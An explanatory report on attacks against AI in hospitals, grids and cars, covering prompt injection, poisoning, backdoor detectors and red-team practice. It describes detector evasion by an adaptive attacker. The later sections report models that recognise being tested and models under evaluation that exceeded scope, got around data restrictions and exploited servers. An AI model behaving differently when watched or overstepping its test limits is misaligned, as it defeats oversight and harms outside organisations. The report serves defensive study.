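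As a defence, the team screened the model's answers. Software picks out the medical terms in an answer and flags the answer if the claimed relation between them, such as a drug treating a disease, is missing from a knowledge graph (a database of accepted relations). The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five flagged items was harmless.

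A hospital could use such a screen without knowing whether or how anyone had poisoned the model. But the screen works only for claims that the software can look up. It could not check the illustrative scan model's ranking, because no database lists the correct order for tonight's scans.

An attacker who can write to the model file doesn't need to poison any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and tests it on a set of 1,025 such facts. The model performed as before on other biomedical tasks. A hash check would catch this change if the attacker made it after the provider signed the file.

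### Altered inputs in hospitals, grids and cars

#### Hospitals

Chatbots may be the easiest target in hospitals. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models. They used a webhook, a small program that passes messages between systems, to deliver hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of all trials and in 91.7% of those testing the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide to pregnant patients. The experiment was entirely digital, assumed that the attacker could already insert text into the conversation, and did not include a pharmacist who could refuse a prescription.

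Zhou, Zuley and colleagues used AI to add or remove signs of cancer in digital mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images* (2021). The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had previously classified correctly. Five radiologists then tried to spot the altered images and found between 29% and 71% of them.

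The attacker in this scenario must be able to replace images on the hospital's network. Someone with that access could also replace brain scans. The radiologist who reads every scan would then be a weaker safeguard than the hospital assumes, because a false image could mislead both the model and the radiologist.

#### Electricity

Control rooms estimate the state of the grid from thousands of meter readings, and their software looks for readings that contradict each other. If a meter at one end of a line shows 100 megawatts and the meter at the other end shows 60, the software flags a possible fault. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker can defeat this check by changing several readings so that they still agree with each other. The attacker needs to know the layout of the grid and control the right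 meters. The paper demonstrated the attack in simulations of standard test grids, the largest with 300 nodes.

Attacking a forecast can take less access. In the 2019 study *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang changed only the temperature data that a load-forecasting model received from an online weather service. Their simulated attacker could push the forecast up or down without knowing the model or the grid. In the simulations, the false forecasts raised costs and led to customers losing power. The illustrative grid model is in almost exactly the same situation, although the simulation had no control-room operator who might question a strange forecast.

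Some forecasting models resist such attacks much better than others. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues tested two in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2024). They altered the models' weather inputs digitally and scored robustness from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). A model for single wind farms scored above 0.78 against every attack. A model for the whole of Germany scored below 0.10, but its score rose above 0.46 after the researchers trained it on altered inputs as well. A utility could ask suppliers for a score like this before it buys a model.

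#### Road vehicles

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier misclassified the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and had full knowledge of it. It did not control the car.

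*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2025 study by Wang, Xie and colleagues, tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems in production cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it.

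That memory can have a large effect. Suppose stickers fool the camera in 84.8% of frames and the car takes 20 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the chance of fooling all 20 would be 0.848²⁰, or about 4%. Real frames resemble each other, so the true chance would be higher, but still well below 84.8%. The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one mistaken frame might be enough.

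### How well detectors work

The language-model scanner mentioned earlier comes from Microsoft, whose *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking openly available models in large numbers. The scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely and looks for fragments of poisoned training data that the model has memorised. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was built from, without running the suspect model, and looks for words to which the new weights respond unusually strongly. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a third method, which feeds the model's answers back to it as new prompts and requires only the ability to send prompts.

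| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The weights, the original model and about five clean variants | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models (2 of 6 before a correction) |
| Output-to-input loops | Only the ability to send prompts | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts; none in one of six models | 2 in 1,185 attempts on clean models |

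The third method is the only one available to a customer who uses a model through a supplier's interface. Its false-alarm rate is low per attempt, but a scan consists of many attempts. If false alarms are spread evenly, a scan of 200 attempts on a clean model has about a 29% chance of producing at least one.

#### Triggers that the detector has not met

Khilar's figure of 14 out of 14 is unusually informative because Khilar committed to the method in writing before creating those backdoors. But both models were small, each with well under a billion parameters.

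Microsoft's approach has trouble with triggers that are ideas rather than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test of the approach's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner did better on another task with variable output, in which poisoned models write insecure code. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

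The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that detectors easily became too specialised. Many detectors that had done well on one round of image models did much worse on models from other rounds.

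Weaker backdoors can also be harder to detect. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. When the testers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. But in a round with question-answering models, performance barely fell. An attacker might accept a weak backdoor if the trigger will appear in the model's inputs thousands of times, so a regulator should not rely on a detector tested only on strong ones.

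#### Attackers who know the detector

Khilar also tested an attacker who knows how the detector works and trains the model to evade it. Detection fell from 14 of 14 to none, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Khilar tested only two models at each setting. The paper also cites mathematical proofs that an attacker who constructs a model's weights directly can hide some backdoors from any practical test. Those proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison data.

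Reese and colleagues found that clean models can cause false alarms because they develop "natural" trojans. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. The distinction matters less to a hospital than to an investigator looking for an intruder, because an attacker could exploit either fault.

Backdoors are also hard to remove after a check flags a model. TrojAI's teams could weaken them but could not be certain of removing them. Khilar's method found traces of the trigger in certain weights, but restoring all of them to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. An operator is therefore safer returning to an earlier approved version, as the electricity company did with version 7, than trying to clean the suspect one.

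The outlook is somewhat better for the small models at the lower levels of the Purdue model. Reese and colleagues report that examining weights is fast and works best on smaller models, provided the tester has clean models for comparison. TrojAI's tests covered images, text, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), but not load forecasting. Someone would have to repeat the tests on grid models before a regulator could set a pass mark for them.

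### From the laboratory to a working service

The expected number of harmful incidents in a year is roughly the number of attempted attacks multiplied by three probabilities: that the attacker gains the necessary access, that the attack then fools the model, and that nothing else prevents the harm. Most of the experiments above measure only the probability that the attack fools the model. The 94.4% success rate against medical chatbots would mean a hundred times as much harm if one attacker in ten could insert text into the conversation than if one in a thousand could, and the experiment provides no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

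The last factor varies by sector. On the grid, a control-room operator can reject an odd forecast, reserve generation can cover part of a shortfall, and protective relays disconnect overloaded equipment without using AI. These measures may prevent lasting damage but still leave a district without power. A driverless taxi may have a map that shows the stop sign. The experiments in the three sectors mostly left out such protections.

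Some researchers conclude that the laboratory work exaggerates the danger. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, argues that academics study mathematically refined attacks while criminals use simpler ones that work well enough. The low ranking that NERC's staff gave to attacks on AI fits this view. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, argues that prompt injection is often more pressing than data poisoning for deployed tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

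Banerjee and Aarne argue the opposite, that governments and companies pay too little attention to tampering with models. They point out that a single researcher poisoned DeepSeek R1. A state could also place insiders at an AI company, or design a backdoor that needs two triggers at once so that it stays dormant during the developer's tests. The trend in Hu and colleagues' results supports this concern, because the same share of poison worked far better in larger models. Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are much larger still, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

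The two sides are partly talking about different systems. An attacker can email a hostile instruction to a utility's office assistant, so the access that the chatbot experiment assumed is easy to get, and the experiment's high success rate is a reason for concern. Putting stickers on a road sign is just as easy, but the tests on production cars suggest that the laboratory figures overstate their effect. Poisoning the grid model's archive requires an intrusion first, and someone who has already broken in may have quicker ways to cause a blackout. An attacker might still choose poisoning to stay hidden until a particular cold evening, and such an attack would leave few incidents to count beforehand.

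## Red-team tests of whole systems and test beds

A red-team test of a whole system can show whether an attacker could reach the model and whether anything else in the service would prevent the harm. Most laboratory experiments leave out both questions. Few results from whole-system tests have been published for AI in hospitals, grids and transport. The US Energy Department has opened facilities for testing the AI used on grids, but nobody has to use them. The most detailed recent results come from two ordinary cyber assessments that CISA published in August 2026. These tested the organisations' networks and staff, but not their AI models.

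### AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming

An ordinary cyber red team tries to break into an organisation as a criminal or a foreign state would, through stolen passwords, deceptive emails and badly configured software. An AI red team usually starts with access to a model and looks for inputs that make it fail. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming and that the two groups should merge. They cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. No cyber paper described a team exploiting an AI component, and no AI paper described agreeing terms with the host beforehand or scanning the target for weaknesses.

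The main argument for testing whole systems is that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or through ordinary software. A driverless car contains several models inside many layers of conventional code, so a team that tests only one part is not imitating a real attacker. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. Cyber teams already have procedures for agreeing what to test and for disclosing flaws, and extending these would take less work than inventing new ones. Poor coordination has let a known flaw recur. Researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that exposed training data, and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

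Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws, and they fear that the structure of cybersecurity would not suit a field that is changing quickly. One real difference is that programmers can often repair a software flaw with a few lines of code, whereas researchers have studied altered images for more than a decade without finding a general defence against them. Sinha and colleagues accept this but point out that cybersecurity also has flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as the Spectre weakness in computer processors. Engineers deal with those by adding other layers of protection.

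The case for merging the two kinds of team is strong in infrastructure, where a model's error nearly always passes through ordinary software before it affects a patient or a power line. But the evidence is a count of publications, and it would be more convincing if someone had had both teams test the same system and compared their findings. A merged team would also need people who know the service, because without a radiologist, for example, the testers might not realise which misranked scans could have led to a death.

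### A test of the scan model

The example below follows the illustrative scan model through a complete test. All its figures are invented.

#### Rules and likely attackers

The hospital, the provider and the red team begin by signing *rules of engagement*, which set out what the testers may attack, when, by what methods and with what legal protection. The hospital can authorise attacks on its own network but not on the provider's cloud, so the provider has to sign too. The rules allow attacks on copies of the model, the image archive and the reading list. They forbid the testers to touch working scanners or real patients' records, and they name someone on each side who can stop the test at any hour. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the parties also agree in advance who will warn other users about a flaw and when the testers may publish it.

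The parties then write a *threat model*, which describes the goals, resources and methods of the attackers that the test will imitate. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often skip this step and concentrate on the model while ignoring easier routes of attack. The hospital chooses two attackers. One is an extortionist with a stolen staff password who wants to prove that the hospital can no longer trust its scans. The other works at an outside clinic and can only send images to the hospital.

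#### Access and attacks

The testers receive more access than either attacker would have, because they have only three weeks, while a real attacker might have a year. The provider gives them the model file, which lets them calculate the smallest change that will hide a bleed. The hospital gives them an ordinary staff account. Their report must then state separately whether an attacker could alter a scan on the network and whether the altered scan would fool the model.

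The testers work on a copy of the reading system filled with old, anonymised scans. They hide the bleed in 120 of 200 scans in a first test using the model file, but in only 30 of 200 without it. The staff account has permission to replace images in the archive, so the extortionist's attack would work from start to finish, though less often than in the first test.

They also find a simpler attack that doesn't require fooling the model. The software sends the model only scans labelled "head". If someone changes the label, the scan never reaches the model and waits in order of arrival. The person at the outside clinic could do this without knowing any machine learning, and a test of the model alone would have missed it.

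For language models, whose answers vary from run to run, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends estimating an attack's success rate from a series of runs. It adds that the attacks must suit the application. A utility's office assistant, for example, would be tested with instructions hidden in invoices and maintenance orders, since a high score against general trick questions would be weak evidence of how it performs in its daily work.

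#### Measuring the harm

The model missed 60% of the altered scans in the first trial, but the hospital needs to know how long a patient with a bleed would wait. If a radiologist takes six minutes per scan, a patient whose bleed the model missed would wait half an hour on a quiet afternoon with five scans ahead, and three hours on a night with one radiologist and 30 scans ahead. The testers can work out these waits by replaying the arrival times from a real night, without delaying anyone's care.

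Each service needs its own measure. The measure might be the shortfall in megawatts and the number of homes that would lose power for the grid model, and the speed at impact for the taxi. Two systems with the same attack success rate can differ greatly on these measures.

#### Report, repair and retest

For every finding, the report gives the access required, the number of attempts and successes, the resulting delay and the steps for repeating the attack. It also lists what the testers did not try, so that nobody assumes an untested route is safe. The provider has to warn other hospitals that use the model. Sinha and colleagues suggest that flaws without a known fix may need coordination among more parties and a longer delay before publication.

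The provider fixes the label flaw in a day by making the software check the image itself. The altered images have no comparable fix, so the hospital stops staff accounts from replacing images and sets a rule that no emergency scan may wait more than 40 minutes, however the model ranks it. That rule may be the most valuable result of the exercise, because it also limits the harm from drift and ordinary model errors.

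The testers must remove any accounts and tools they created. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes an assessment in which a red team entered a critical-infrastructure organisation through something an earlier security assessor had left behind. Repair can also take longer than the test's sponsors expect. In an assessment of a federal agency that began in early 2023, CISA first imitated a long attack by a hostile state, without notice, and then spent about three months working with the agency's staff.

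In the retest, the team repeats the original attacks and adds variations, since a repair may block only the exact version in the report. The provider also reruns the ordinary accuracy tests, in case the repair has damaged something else. If none of 60 new attempts succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate, but only for attacks like the ones the team tried. Srivastava and colleagues stress that red-teaming has to be repeated, especially after structural changes to the application.

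### From a test environment to live equipment

An electricity company cannot copy its grid for testing the way a hospital can copy most of its reading system. For such cases, the voluntary joint guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partners recommends testing a system in increasingly realistic stages. The table applies these stages to an AI system that adjusts voltage automatically.

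| Stage | Example | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built test environment | The model controls a small simulated network | Wrong outputs; weakness to altered readings | Real timing, data formats and equipment |
| Realistic non-production system, including hardware in the loop | The model controls a real device connected to a simulated grid | Delays; incompatible software; the response of real equipment | Conditions that nobody thought to simulate |
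| Production | The model controls a limited part of the live network, with staff ready to take over | The effects of real demand, weather and working practices | Attacks too dangerous to try |

The early tests can be crude, which makes them quick to repeat. The second stage uses *hardware in the loop*, which connects real equipment to a simulator. The simulator calculates the voltage, the real transformer controller reacts to it, and the simulator calculates how the grid would respond. This kind of test would suit NERC's scenario of a poisoned model that switches transformer settings back and forth. Engineers could see whether the controller's own limits stopped the switching before customers lost power. Where physical effects don't matter, software copies of controllers are faster.

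The guidance sets no number of hours and no pass mark for moving a system into production, so an impatient operator could decide that a week was enough. Instead of running the early tests itself, an operator can ask the supplier what it tested and with which operating systems and communication protocols. That may be the only realistic option for a small utility, but it leaves the supplier judging its own product.

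Testing should continue after release. CISA and its partners list regular red-teaming even for a maintenance-prediction system that can only read data from the equipment. Such a system can't open a breaker, but a false prediction could lead a crew to leave a failing generator in service.

### Facilities for energy, medicine and vehicles

The Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. Users upload a model that supports grid operations or planning and run a range of attacks on it. According to CESER (2026), the results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it. Because users can run the same tests on every model, a utility could measure how much more robust one load-forecasting product is than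 another.

Mjölnir is open to utilities, grid operators, suppliers and research institutions, among others. CESER's announcement contains no test results and mentions no requirement to use the testbed. Uploading a model separates it from the utility's archive, passwords and control room, so a good score would mainly provide the same kind of evidence as laboratory experiments. That would still be better than a supplier's unsupported assurance.

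In July, CESER (2026) added Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents in simulated power systems and OT environments. It offers two main methods. In *configuration transfer*, the tester changes one component, such as the instructions or available tools, and measures the effect. For example, a utility could give an agent permission to close maintenance orders and measure how much more damage a hidden instruction then does. In *limit discovery*, the tester makes a task steadily harder until the model fails. CESER argues that fixed benchmarks can miss how an AI system behaves when its surroundings change. Its announcement gives no results for Stormbreaker either.

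Idaho National Laboratory can get much closer to the physical effect. Its test grid handles up to 138 kilovolts, a voltage that many American utilities use for regional transmission, and engineers can stress it without endangering customers. The laboratory's programme for AI on the grid is TAIGR (Testing for AI Grid Resilience). Suppliers at its first workshop, in 2025, admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools (Huffman, 2025, *TAIGR*). The workshop led to AMARANTH, an Energy Department-funded project to examine the safety and resilience of AI on the grid.

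TAIGR is voluntary, and in August 2025 its working groups still had to develop their test procedures. The laboratory modelled it on an existing programme that tests industrial control equipment for vulnerabilities. That precedent suggests suppliers will submit products if they trust the method, but a voluntary programme may attract mainly suppliers who expect to do well.

Other American laboratories offer parts of the same service. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI test beds at seven national laboratories, although they are mainly for trying out computing hardware and applications. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has an isolated "cyber range" for attacking AI models and can connect the range to real devices. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes a project with Cornell Tech to develop a structured method for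 red-teaming AI systems that detect attacks on solar panels and other small power sources. The plan for the second phase is to test the detection software with hardware in the loop.

Medicine and transport also have shared test facilities, which developers use voluntarily. Mcity, at the University of Michigan, is a test track with mock streets and working traffic signals. TEF-Health, a European network led by the Charité hospital in Berlin, gives developers of medical AI access to testing sites. Neither is primarily a red-teaming facility, but a taxi company could use a track to learn what its car does after stickers fool the camera, which the stop-sign experiments did not measure.

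### CISA's tests of two organisations

CISA's red team attacked two critical-infrastructure organisations at the same time, a government-sector organisation and a water utility, and published the results on 25 August 2026. Starks (2026) notes in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that CISA carries out these assessments only on request. Some banks, by contrast, undergo compulsory tests.

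At the government organisation, the team found a web application that still had its default password and used it to send deceptive emails from an internal address. It gained control of four workstations and then reached sensitive business systems and cloud accounts. The security software raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms buried them. Staff looked at one set of genuine alerts but could not establish who owned the affected system and marked the alerts as false, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. The testers read the security team's email and confirmed that nobody had noticed them.

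The water utility did much better at first. Three employees clicked on malicious links, but the security staff isolated the computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which cut off the red team's access. The red team then asked the utility's IT staff for the access it would have had if nobody had noticed, an arrangement known as "assume breach".

From there the team gained full control of the utility's business network and could read every employee's cloud email. It had found passwords in plain text and accounts with far more access than they needed. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA identified no previously unknown software flaw. The team also reached a gateway computer on the edge of the control network, but the defenders detected and isolated it. "Fully compromised" therefore refers to the business network and cloud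 accounts. The testers did not take control of pumps or valves.

*CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), an analysis by WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, attributes the utility's quick response to knowing what normal activity looked like and giving its defenders authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget. This is plausible, but two volunteers are too few to establish the cause or to show how other utilities would perform.

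The published accounts of the assessments suggest that an attacker could use weaknesses unrelated to AI to gain the access needed to poison a training archive. The accounts do not describe an attack on an AI model, so the assessments provide no evidence about how well AI models resist poisoning or evasion.

The assume-breach stage is also worth copying. If the test had ended after 20 minutes, the utility would have received an excellent report while its passwords remained exposed. A red team that fails to get into a hospital's network should likewise be given access to the scan model to test what would happen if a better attacker got in.

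### Models that recognise a test

A test gives a false result if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the language model GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Testers can no longer assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use, though recognising a test does not prove that it behaves better during one.

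Red-team tests can understate a system's failure rate if the system recognises them. Suppose a utility's office assistant recognises 40% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but obeys a hidden instruction in 5% of the rest. The testers will measure a failure rate of 3%, while the rate in daily use is 5%. If the assistant recognised every test, they would measure zero.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work. For example, they can put the hidden instruction in a copy of a real invoice and send it during office hours, among hundreds of harmless invoices. They can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its logged behaviour in service. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test.

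The small predictive models that forecast electricity demand or rank medical scans have no comparable understanding of their situation, but their makers could still build in a way to recognise a test. Volkswagen did this without AI. American regulators exposed in 2015 that its engine software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Secret test cases and trials under real operating conditions make such cheating harder.

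### Tests that reach real systems

A red-team test can also harm people outside it. In 2026, several AI developers discovered that models under test had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search missed some of the records.

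In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. The model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since changed this practice.

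Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behaviour. Models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data and exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

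The same mistakes could be much more dangerous near operating equipment. A website can usually recover from an unwanted form submission, but a command that opens the wrong breaker can cut power to a hospital before anyone reads the log. Some older industrial controllers stop working when they receive unexpected network traffic, so even a routine scan for weaknesses can interrupt a service.

American agencies responded in October with voluntary guidance on test environments, which Johnson (2026) describes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The guidance advises developers to use AI for red-teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. It recommends independent auditors and a policy on when to shut a test down, and warns against relying solely on other AI systems to supervise a test. The president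 of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had told Congress that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for that supervision because of the volume of records.

This advice partly conflicts with the FBI's recommendation to automate testing to keep up with automated attackers. An operator can follow both by running AI attackers only on a copy that has no physical connection to the live network, and having people test live equipment. Before each run, someone should try to reach the outside world from inside the copy. Telling the AI that it is isolated does not replace this check, as Anthropic's four incidents showed.

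Some tests on live systems are still necessary, because no copy is perfect. The electricity company could run them during planned maintenance, when staff are already controlling the equipment by hand. The hospital would need similar care with its reading list, because ten fake urgent scans, at six minutes each, would keep a real patient waiting for an hour.

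## What deployed systems have shown

Deployment exposes a system to conditions that its testers did not foresee or could not stage. The best public records of the resulting failures concern driverless taxis that kept entering closed freeway lanes and a hospital model that missed most cases of sepsis. Neither failure involved an attacker. Energy companies have disclosed hardly any AI failures, which may be due to secrecy or limited use of AI as much as to good performance.

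### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients treated early are more likely to survive. Epic, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes how the first version fed laboratory results, medication, demographic details and other data into a fairly simple statistical formula.

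In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested that version on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, and the model detected only 33% of those cases. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

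Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

A sepsis model can also score well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. Doctors who suspect it order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders go into the record the model uses. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. On the remaining predictions, the Epic model did about as well as guessing.

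The alerts may still help patients despite the model's poor accuracy. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A model that would only tire the staff of one department may be of some value in another that has a pharmacist ready to respond.

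Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance varied widely between institutions, and staff still faced many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that every hospital using the model validate it locally.

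Version 2's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether the tester counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each stay is counted once, with 14.5% of flagged patients developing sepsis. When every prediction was judged separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The model recalculates its score throughout a stay, so counting by stay can give it credit for a single high score at any point, but nurses have to deal with each alert. If a regulator required an AUC of at least 0.8 without saying what to count, the supplier could pass by reporting the per-stay result.

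### Recalls and local testing of medical AI

Epic sold its sepsis model without FDA clearance, so no regulator had reviewed it before hospitals started using it. Devices that the FDA has reviewed also fail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) checked 950 authorised AI devices against the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

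The early recalls suggest that longer trials would have caught some of the faults. The other 890 devices may also have faults, because a recall happens only after someone notices a problem. A recall can also be minor, since a software recall often means updating a device that stays in use.

Reports of harm to individual patients are an even weaker source of evidence. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the FDA's adverse-event reports for AI devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. The system is better suited to sudden failures, such as a pump stopping, than to gradual ones, such as a model slowly becoming less accurate for one group of patients.

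Hospitals can check for such faults themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have checked. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey put the share checking accuracy at about four-fifths. Both accuracy figures may overstate how thoroughly hospitals check, because a "yes" could mean a detailed study of every model or a quick look at one.

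Even a fairly small hospital could have found a fault as large as the one in Michigan. Among 1,000 past stays, about 70 would involve sepsis, and a model that catches a third of them would miss about 47. Chance would shift the measured share of cases caught by around 11 percentage points either way, which is too little to make such a model look good. Having clinicians read the records and decide which patients really had sepsis would be the slow part.

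### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, builds its driving system and operates the cars, so it can spot a fault across its fleet much sooner than a supplier whose model runs in hundreds of separate hospitals. Its record for 2026 is unusually detailed because the company must report each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

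On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

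The update did not solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

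California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026. A new recall covers all 4,488 cars, and Waymo is keeping them off freeways while it works on a permanent repair. The company says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

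An earlier repair may also have failed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus but could set off again while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). NHTSA is now investigating whether the software update worked, because most of the school-bus violations came after Waymo installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

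Other recalls in 2026 also concerned unusual situations. One came after an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). Another came after a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer directing traffic, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

The failed repairs are a stronger argument for compulsory testing than the original faults. Nobody can foresee every odd situation on a road, but Waymo knew after April that closed freeway lanes were a problem. Its July recall report lists the software changes but gives no test results for them. A regulator could require those results before the cars return to the road, including results for variations such as a closed ramp, a gap between cones and a moving police roadblock.

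### How a safer system can still fail in a rare setting

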